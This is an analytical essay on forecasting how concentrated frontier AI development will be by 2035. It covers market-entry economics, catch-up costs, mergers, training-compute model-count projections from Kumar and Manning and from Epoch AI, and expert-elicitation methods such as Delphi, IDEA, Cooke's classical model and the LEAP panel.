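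Whether the loop reduces the number of frontier developers depends on how one counts them. Suppose two labs are identical except that one started six months earlier, and each lab's progress depends only on how good its own AI is. The second lab then passes every milestone six months after the first. If progress accelerates, that six-month gap becomes a larger and larger difference in ability. Counting every lab within a year of the leader would always give two developers, but counting only labs within a set number of points of the leader's score would soon give one. The first lab's lead would also grow in months only if it had a further advantage, such as more computing power or tools it does not sell.

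No company has pulled far ahead so far. Anthropic briefly held first place on a leaderboard of user votes in March 2024, and Google took it in early August, but OpenAI soon regained it. The leader of the Intelligence Index also changed twice in late 2026, though the same three companies still held the top places. Such frequent changes are good evidence against a monopoly but weak evidence that frontier development is spreading to more companies.

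Data from users could create another feedback loop, since more users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop, and the market tips toward a single company when the ratio of how strongly use improves the data to how fast the data loses value exceeds a critical level. Korinek and Vipra are less worried, because user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging companies can benefit more from new data than leading ones if each additional batch is worth much less than the one before.

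Scarce inputs favor the companies that already have them. Besides the chip bottlenecks that Akimitsu measured, Korinek and Vipra point to a limited supply of skilled researchers. These researchers want to work where there is computing power and where other skilled researchers are, so a new company has to pay them a premium to move. Publishers have also closed off much of the free data. In one study Korinek and Vipra cite, 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes computing power and so makes training more expensive.

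### The falling cost of catching up

The diffusion camp's best evidence is how quickly the cost of matching earlier AI results falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a system to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a given result by about 72 percent a year.

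Pilz and colleagues show that such improvements have both an access effect and a performance effect. In their model, a developer's spending buys computation, which yields performance. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less when efficiency improves, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets more from its existing budget. For example, a university may become able to train last year's best model, but by then the leader has used the same better chips and algorithms to build a new one.

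A developer with less money therefore follows the leader at a distance, and the distance can be estimated. Suppose the leader spends *r* times as much as a follower, both budgets grow at the same rate, and everyone has the same technology. If growing budgets and better technology together multiply the leader's effective computing power by *g* each year, the follower lags by

$$L = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

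Spending grows 3.09-fold a year, which combined with the efficiency gains above makes *g* about 11. A developer with an eleventh of the leader's budget would be one year behind. If China has a sixteenth of American computing power, as 80,000 Hours estimates, it should be about 14 months behind. Epoch AI's shares imply a seven-to-one ratio, which should put China about ten months behind.

The actual lag is shorter, about six or seven months, and copying is a likely reason. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without copying, which is near the upper figure here. The match could be a coincidence, because the efficiency figures come from image recognition and the ratios compare whole countries rather than companies. Still, copying seems to shorten the lag by several months, so the forecast depends partly on whether it continues.

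Some forms of copying have become harder. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly through employees changing jobs, leaks, and other labs making the same discovery. Open-weight releases make copying easier, since rivals can study and adapt the model itself. Epoch AI estimates that anyone who can run the open-weight GLM-5.3 has a model close to the frontier of half a year earlier.

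The leader can also pull away if it increases its spending faster than the others. Pilz and colleagues report that spending by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. Assuming that all budgets grow equally therefore probably overstates the followers' ability to keep up. A ceiling on useful performance would help the followers most. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget brings almost no advantage. If general AI models reached a similar ceiling, the leader could make no further useful gains and the others would catch up.

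Without a ceiling, both camps can be right. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4, but only a handful were competing for first place. Forecasts that many labs would soon build GPT-4-level systems and that few would build the best systems of late 2024 would both have been correct. Likewise, dozens of organizations could build a system like Claude Fable 5.2 in 2035 while only three could build the best system of that year.

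CFR asked about the best systems of 2035, so a respondent who answers "dozens" needs to believe that progress will reach a ceiling, that copying will become nearly immediate, or that many developers will have money that doesn't depend on sales. An expected fall in the price of today's models doesn't support that answer.

### New entrants, mergers and a possible crash

Some developers don't have to earn back their training costs, although the entry model assumes they do. Meta earns its money from advertising and gave away its Llama models, and Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. In the overview *AI Market Clarity*, the investor Gil names SSI and Thinking Machines Lab as newer entrants with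 strong researchers but thinks they might be acquired.

States are the most important potential entrants of this kind, since a government that wants its own frontier model for security reasons need not make a profit. A few such projects would increase the number of frontier developers regardless of revenue. But the large public programs that Korinek and Vipra describe are for chips: more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and a $47.5 billion fund in China. These programs make it easier for domestic companies to get hardware, but they don't create new developers. All seven developers within a year of the frontier are companies, so state-funded entry is still mostly a prediction. Reaching dozens of frontier developers would require many governments to cover rapidly rising costs.

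Mergers reduce the number of competitors, although many recent deals were not formally mergers. In 2024, Microsoft paid $650 million to license the technology of the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists similar deals, including Google's $2.7 billion arrangement with Character.AI and Nvidia's $20 billion license from the chipmaker Groq. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for several of these deals. None of the start-ups was among the top four labs in November 2024, so the deals have removed possible future competitors rather than leaders.

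*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like those of the American railroads could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, with seven financial groups controlling two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that US data-center spending will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24 percent for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

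This argument became somewhat more urgent in November 2026, as technology shares fell. Krugman reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 percent from their peak. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) describes a week in which the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value. But The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion that same month, most of it in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors were still willing to finance at least one leading developer with no other business to support it.

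A crash might also help new entrants match older models, because it could leave behind cheap data centers, and Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could survive as a basis for later innovation. But building the next frontier model would still take a lot of new money when investors were least willing to provide it. A crash would therefore probably increase concentration at the frontier, where a single merger would reduce the number of companies from three to two.

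Counting the companies also overstates how separate some of them are. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that deals in which cloud companies trade computing power for shares tie AI developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all invested in the $26 billion private placement that accompanied Anthropic's public offering. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and is one of its two closest rivals. Few forecasts address whether such ties leave three independent actors or effectively fewer.

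### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) arranges many of these uncertainties into four scenarios that depend on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | Generic AI: training gets much cheaper and more companies catch up with the frontier | Brent Crude AI: models are alike, as oil is, but only very large companies can produce them |
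| **Distinct models** | Specialized Frontiers: general models are much alike, but separate frontiers last in fields with their own data | Big AI: scaling keeps working and each generation needs more money, data and computing power |

Big AI and Brent Crude AI have few frontier developers, and Generic AI has many. Specialized Frontiers is harder to classify, because there could be dozens of leading companies overall but only one or two in each field. In the entry model, capital barriers raise *F* and interchangeable products lower *m*. Brent Crude AI has both, so it could support even fewer profitable developers than Big AI. Gahntz thinks that only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the frontier labs. He also expects chip and computing providers to do well in all four scenarios, so other parts of the industry could be concentrated even if there were many model developers.

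Scenarios like these can show why the market might end up with a particular number of developers and who would gain. They also help identify policies that make sense in several futures, such as Gahntz's recommendation to make it easier to switch cloud providers. But he doesn't say how likely each scenario is, and no outcome could prove the set of scenarios wrong. Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes the full scenario less likely to come true.

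A probability can be scored and revised, but it doesn't include the reasons behind it. Suppose one forecaster gives Big AI a 60 percent chance and Brent Crude AI 5 percent, and another reverses those numbers. Both would put the chance of few general-purpose frontier developers at about 65 percent and get the same score for that forecast. But the first expects labs with large profits and customers who depend on them, while the second expects labs selling similar models at low prices. They would probably want different policies.

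Forecasters can combine the two methods by attaching probabilities to scenarios. The scenarios then need exact boundaries, such as a maximum gap between the top five models for "interchangeable" and a dollar figure for "a lot of capital". Gahntz's categories have no such thresholds, so two people looking at the 2035 market could disagree about which scenario had come true.

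## Forecasts from trends in training compute

Forecasters who work with training compute can state exact thresholds, which Gahntz's scenarios lack, and they have more than a decade of data to extend. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses such data to estimate how many AI models will exceed various thresholds by the end of each year up to 2028. It forecasts the number of models rather than developers because Kumar and Manning wanted to know how many models governments would have to regulate. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a US rule from the last days of the Biden administration used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Kumar and Manning still had to make an assumption about how many developers can compete at the largest scale, and that assumption largely determines what their forecast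 implies about concentration.

### From total computing power to a count of models

The method has five steps.

1. Project the total computing power used for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast written for the *AI 2027* scenario has total AI compute growing 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give the second figure three times the weight of the first, which makes the median growth rate 4.1-fold a year.
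2. Set aside part of the total for training models that developers will release: 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. Choose the size of the year's largest model, as a fraction of all the compute set aside for training.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes by the 2017-2023 pattern. In those years, each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much compute in total. About 90 percent therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 9 percent to the next tenfold range down.
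5. Fill each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran this simulation 1,000 times with different growth rates and other inputs. The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Year | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by year-end | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
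|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32-64) | 7 (3-11) | 14 (7-25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51-119) | 24 (12-38) | 15 (6-29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76-201) | 47 (27-81) | 16 (7-31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103-306) | 81 (45-148) | 15 (7-35) |

The two fixed thresholds have cumulative counts, so a model from 2023 stays in them forever. The last column covers only one year's releases.

The growth rate matters less than one might expect. Giving the two growth estimates equal weight raises the 2028 median for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from 165 to 195. Giving smaller models a bigger part of the compute can raise it to 359. Kumar and Manning tried this because the database leaves out many smaller models, which also makes their main medians likely to be too low. (Two of their other sensitivity tables, for quite different assumptions, have the same number in every cell, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

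### The largest model share

The fraction in the third step is the largest model share, which is the part of a year's training compute that goes into that year's largest model. If the share is 0.5, at most two developers can train a model of that size, and if it is 0.05, up to twenty can, assuming that no developer trains two such models in a year. Kumar and Manning interpret the share as the degree of concentration among developers at the largest scale.

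The largest model's share of each year's recorded training compute shows no clear trend. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46 percent in 2020, Google's Minerva 15 percent in 2022, Gemini Ultra about 37 percent in 2023, and the largest model of 2024 about 10 percent. For 2025-2028, Kumar and Manning drew the share at random from a distribution between 5 and 50 percent, centered at about 16 percent. A share of 16 percent would allow about six developers. The full range allows two to twenty, so it excludes both a monopoly and the "dozens" of CFR's survey, at least at the very largest scale.

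Kumar and Manning used a different distribution for past years, in which every value between 0.05 and 0.5 was equally likely. They changed it for the future because they expected more developers to train the largest models, and they named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Inflection was a poor example, given its 2024 deal with Microsoft. Shares above 0.25, which leave room for at most three developers, make up about 56 percent of draws from the old distribution but only about 20 percent from the new one. If the results suggest that AI development will spread, it is mostly because Kumar and Manning assumed it would.

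Newer data give some reason to doubt that expectation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued and the fraction of all compute used for training stayed the same, the largest model share would double every year, rising from 0.16 to 1 in under three years. One of the trends has to change before then. The comparison is also loose because the two rates cover different periods, and chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Still, Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, which could raise the largest model share.

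### Why one count grows and the other stays flat

A short calculation shows where both patterns in the table come from. Let *T* be the compute spent on training in a year and *s* the largest model share, so that the largest model has size $M = sT$. Under the historical pattern, spending on models up to a given size is proportional to that size. Spending on models between *m* and *m* + *dm* is then $T\,dm/M$, and each of these models costs *m*. Dividing the spending by the cost and adding up from a threshold *C* to the largest model gives the number of new models above the threshold:

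$$N = \int_C^M \frac{T}{M}\,\frac{dm}{m} = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{M}{C}.$$

If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, $M/C$ is always 10 and the number of models is $2.3/s$, regardless of total compute. With *s* at 0.16, the formula gives about 15 models a year, and Kumar and Manning's medians are 14 to 16. The formula also works for their other relative thresholds. It gives about 7 models within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) of the largest run, where their medians are 6 to 8, and about 22 within one and a half orders of magnitude, where their medians are 20 to 24. So the flat forecast follows from the assumed largest model share. It would have been equally flat, at a different level, if they had assumed two developers or twenty.

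If the threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, $M/C$ grows with the largest run. Each year then adds about nine more new models than the year before, since $\ln 4.1$ divided by 0.16 is about nine. This is close to the pattern in the table, where the medians rise by 22, 32, 40 and 48, so each rise is 8 to 10 larger than the last. The count would grow faster each year even if the number of developers at the frontier never changed.

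The relative threshold is closer to CFR's question, which was about a moving frontier. A tenth of the leader's compute means a lag of about a year, so the last column of the table roughly corresponds to the one-year rule, but it counts models.

### Tests against past years

Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and all 24 of the actual counts fell inside the 90 percent intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the intervals for future years will hold too, but it is weaker than that because they had already used data from 2017 to 2023 to set the pattern of model sizes and the range of the largest model share. They chose the top of that range to accommodate GPT-3's 46 percent in 2020. The check therefore shows that the method can reproduce the counts for years it was based on. It also used the old distribution for the share, so it didn't test the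 one used for the forecasts.

Some of the 24 successes were also easy. In four of them, the simulation gave an interval of zero to zero and the actual number was zero. Others had wide intervals. For 2023, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 5 to 35, and the actual number was 11. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so the number of near-frontier models can more than double in a year even when the median forecast hardly changes.

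A month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported a stricter test of a similar method. It extended trends from data up to 2022 and compared the predicted counts with the models released in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These errors are moderate, given that about 20 models crossed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024, but Epoch AI tested a simpler version of the method than the one it used for its projections.

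### Many models from one or two developers

The two forecasts roughly agree on the number of models. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, and Kumar and Manning projected 24 at the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run. That implies a largest model share of 0.2 and room for five developers, close to Kumar and Manning's six. Both groups relied on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

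Epoch AI was more open about concentration being an input. It chose three values for the number of new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and combined them with different assumptions about investment and the total number of models:

| Scenario | Near-frontier models in 2030 (input) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030 (output) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 | 61 |
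| Median | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 56 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, but there are still 61 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This forecast is compatible with the view of CFR's concentrated camp.

The median value of 11 assumes that growth continues at the 11 percent a year seen since 2010. Epoch AI calls this historical trend weak and bases the conservative value on the median over the whole period, three models a year. Only the aggressive scenario has dozens of near-frontier models. It would need about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, while most projections Epoch AI cites for all AI use center on about 100. Its largest cluster of chips would cost $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this plausible but unlikely. The power limit rules out only the combination of many developers and enormous training runs, because dozens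 of developers would need much less power if the largest runs were smaller.

### What the counts can confirm

Epoch AI's most recent count of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, includes 33 models, plus 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Both 33 and the combined total of 55 are within Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. There were about 24 such models at the end of 2024, so about nine were added in the next half-year. At that rate, the count would have reached about 42 at the end of 2025 and would be about 60 at the end of 2026. Both numbers are below the forecast medians of 45 and 77 but inside the intervals. These are extrapolations, and there is no actual count yet to compare with the 2026 forecast.

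The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and Z.ai had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. By number of models, this is as concentrated as a field of about seven equal developers. The forecast rise from 45 models at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 implies 40 new models a year, which the same 12 developers could supply without any new entrants if each released three or four a year.

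The list also differs from a ranking by capability. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the 12, yet both were within a year of the leader in late 2026. Their models may have been among the 22 uncertain cases, or the companies may have got good results from less compute. Inflection is on the list twice, although it had stopped competing to build frontier models.

Fewer developers had models close to the frontier. The largest run in the mid-2025 count was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Four models released in 2025 by xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had estimates within a factor of ten of it. Another five had no numerical estimate but might qualify, which would bring the total to nine and add Google as a fourth developer. Four to nine models in half a year fits the forecast of 14 for the full year. These figures suggest two or three models per developer, so 15 models a year would come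 from five to eight developers. At the same rate, the 2028 interval of 7 to 35 models would mean about two to 17 developers. The low end fits CFR's concentrated camp, and the high end approaches "dozens".

Undisclosed training compute weakens all of these comparisons. Eight of the 33 models have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Its estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and many models are within that factor of the threshold. It calculated slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but rounded up because the model outperformed a predecessor trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In the wider database, Epoch AI treats a "confident" estimate as accurate within a factor of three and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

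The problem is worse at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, only Grok-3 was clearly above that threshold. A speculative estimate put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, with a range starting at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, as the largest known training run. At most three models are therefore known to be above the threshold, while Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 12 to 38. But if frontier training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok-3, the largest run by November 2026 would be around 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than ten times the largest known one. Developers have scaled up more slowly, stopped publishing the figures, or both, and outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each explains.

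Secrecy could also look like concentration, because a developer that publishes nothing may drop out of the count while still building frontier models. In 2023, training compute was known for only 44 of 70 notable new models. Developers are supposed to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the Commission may eventually have a better count than the public. Epoch AI names forecasting the number of developers as a priority for further work. It considers its own method less reliable after 2030, and the date in CFR's question is 2035.

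## Structured elicitation and expert panels

Trends in training compute are a weak guide to 2035, so forecasts for that year depend heavily on judgment. Structured elicitation is a way of collecting expert judgments by a fixed protocol. Organizers define the quantity in advance and ask experts how uncertain they are. They usually also show experts each other's answers or give more weight to those who do well on a test. CFR's survey did neither, and its respondents each set a slider once, without giving a range.

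### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the oldest of these protocols, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts first answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median, the spread and the reasons for unusual answers, and the experts answer again. The rounds end when the answers stop changing or the budget runs out. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, junior members have less reason to defer to famous ones, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

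In an early trial of the Delphi method that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest. The trial showed that feedback produces agreement, but nobody ever learned the right number, so it couldn't show whether feedback improves accuracy. Harold Sackman, also at RAND, argued in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that such agreement can come from pressure to conform. But in a 1999 review of experiments, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups beat a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Many of those studies, however, asked students almanac questions, which are very different from a ten-year forecast.

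Standard Delphi feedback could mislead a group as divided as CFR's, because an expert who sees only the median might move toward a position nobody has argued for. The facilitator would need to show the full spread of answers and the reasons on each side.

The IDEA protocol lets experts talk to each other. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how likely the range is to contain the truth.
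2. **Discuss.** The experts see all the answers under pseudonyms, explain their reasons and clear up different readings of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second answer, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages the second answers.

IDEA never requires participants to agree. The discussion step would be especially useful for a question about "actors", because someone who counts countries would soon notice that the others are counting companies.

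### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The experts answer these alongside the real questions. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, test or real, every expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

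The weight depends first on calibration. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 percent of the true values should fall below her 5th percentiles, 45 percent between those and her medians, 45 percent between her medians and her 95th percentiles, and 5 percent above those. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the observed shares $s_i$. The mismatch over *N* test questions is

$$I = \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

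For a well-calibrated expert, $2NI$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a mismatch at least as large as the observed one by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff can get no weight.

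Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer 20 test questions. Ben gives narrower ranges, so his information score is twice Ana's, but seven of the true values fall outside his ranges.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 10 | 6 |
| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 8 | 7 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 4 |
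| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.026 |
| Information score (assumed) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.58 | 0.031 |
| Share of the weight | 95% | 5% |

Suppose Ana gives a 70 percent chance that at most ten developers will be at the frontier in 2035, and Ben gives 10 percent. A simple average is 40 percent, while Cooke's weights give 67 percent. But three test questions can change which expert gets more weight. If three of Ben's seven misses had landed inside his ranges, leaving two above and two below, his calibration score would be 0.62. He would then get 56 percent of the weight, and the combined forecast would drop to 36 percent.

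Colson and Cooke (2017), who use the model themselves, tested it on data from 33 past studies. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, which makes the test easy to pass. When the weights were set on 80 percent of the questions and judged on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. On the held-out questions, performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones, but they did better overall because their narrower ranges made them about twice as informative.

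Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, found a weaker result in 2008 by leaving out one test question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he checked, and chance alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Cooke's supporters replied that Clemen's method was biased against performance weights. The larger 2017 study favors the model, but Cooke, who invented the model, was one of the study's two authors.

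A second dispute, over whether the test questions resemble the real question closely enough, matters more for a forecast of concentration. An analyst could ask how many developers trained a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP last year, or how far the best open-weight model trailed the leader. Good answers show that an expert knows the current industry, but they are weaker evidence that she can predict a treaty or a state-funded project nine years ahead. Even so, 20 such questions would have made CFR's survey much more useful by showing which of its two camps knew more about frontier development.

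### A workshop on government-led AI

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop that used the IDEA protocol on a related question. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to make AI research ten times faster. The question assumed that someone in the United States would build such a system first, by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

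The average forecast was 34 percent, with the forecasters averaging 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. The average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. The organizers defined this interval as the range in which each participant expected the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information to fall.

Participants privately gave a first forecast, then saw the others' forecasts and reasons, and then saw data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects in that set but only 23 percent of the historical AI developments. A tool that weighted all five categories of innovation equally gave 59 percent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of these data, but the final average stayed far below 59 percent. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than replace them,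 and four thought the system might arrive before the government could organize a project.

The participants also estimated the chance of each form that a successful project could take. These estimates add up to 34 percent, and each form would have a different effect on the number of frontier developers:

| Form of government-led project | Probability | Likely effect on the number of actors |
|---|---|---|
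| Consortium of several labs | 14% | Fewer if the labs merge, no change if they only coordinate |
| One private contractor | 9% | None |
| Government lab | 4% | One more, if private labs continue |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | None, since a state lab replaces a private one |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | None |

Sixteen of the 34 points go to projects that leave the number of developers unchanged. Only the consortium would clearly merge existing actors, and Chinese developers and any American companies outside it would remain. A government lab could have a larger effect than the table suggests. One participant imagined that the government might ban this kind of research at private companies and hire their staff, which would remove several actors at once. Still, the workshop results give little support to the idea that the US government will reduce the frontier to one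 national project. Participants were asked who would be first, not how many others would be close behind, so their answer is compatible with either of CFR's camps.

The 4 percent for nationalization also can't be used as the missing probability for CFR's nationalization event, because it covers only a takeover during the winning project. If the government took over before the project began, the project would count as a government lab, and if it took over after training ended, the project would not count as government-led. Two participants thought a takeover after training was the more likely kind.

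### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys a fixed group every month, so it can track how events change people's views in a way that a three-hour workshop cannot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

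People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs were 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances and found that it made little difference. This is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

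For each question, panelists see background information, past data and the rules for deciding the outcome. For most quantities they give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. The institute plans to pay prizes for accuracy, and it scores percentiles with a rule that penalizes the two directions of error differently. If *q* is a forecaster's 75th percentile and *x* is the outcome, the penalty is

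$$0.75\,(x-q) \text{ if } x > q, \qquad 0.25\,(q-x) \text{ if } x < q.$$

A forecaster whose 75th percentile is 12 developers loses 3 points if the outcome is 16 and 1 point if it is 8, because the penalty is 0.75 points for each developer above her forecast and 0.25 for each one below. Her best strategy is to report the number she thinks has a 75 percent chance of being high enough. At the 25th percentile, the two penalties are swapped.

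Murphy and colleagues used percentiles to separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, two things that CFR's slider mixes together. Across their questions, disagreement accounted for 51 percent of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49 percent. If the same were true of concentration, many people in each of CFR's camps would give the other camp's outcome a substantial chance.

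LEAP's first three waves include no question about how many developers will be at the frontier or what share each company will have. The results the institute highlighted from waves four, eight and nine don't cover these topics either, but they are only part of each wave's results. The institute has also run waves on robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics, and such a question would fit naturally in the last of these.

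For one question in the third wave, panelists forecast the gap between closed and open-weight models by predicting the average scores of the best of each on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Murphy and colleagues give no figures for these predictions in the text of their summary. The predictions would be hard to convert into a number of developers anyway, because the gap in scores shrinks once both kinds of model get nearly everything right, even if open-weight developers are as many months behind as before. Epoch AI also measures the delay, and finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

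The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarizes wave four of LEAP, in which the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, the only one of its three with dozens of near-frontier models, needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone. The median forecast therefore implies far too little capacity for dozens of developers to train models on that scale.

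Governments may also influence who can compete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because the resolution criteria cover only first public releases, and both models were already out.

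### A vote reported as a probability

Clear rules do not help if respondents misread the question. In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23 percent for rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress.

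The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these are different quantities. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it does not. The average share she expects is then

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%.$$

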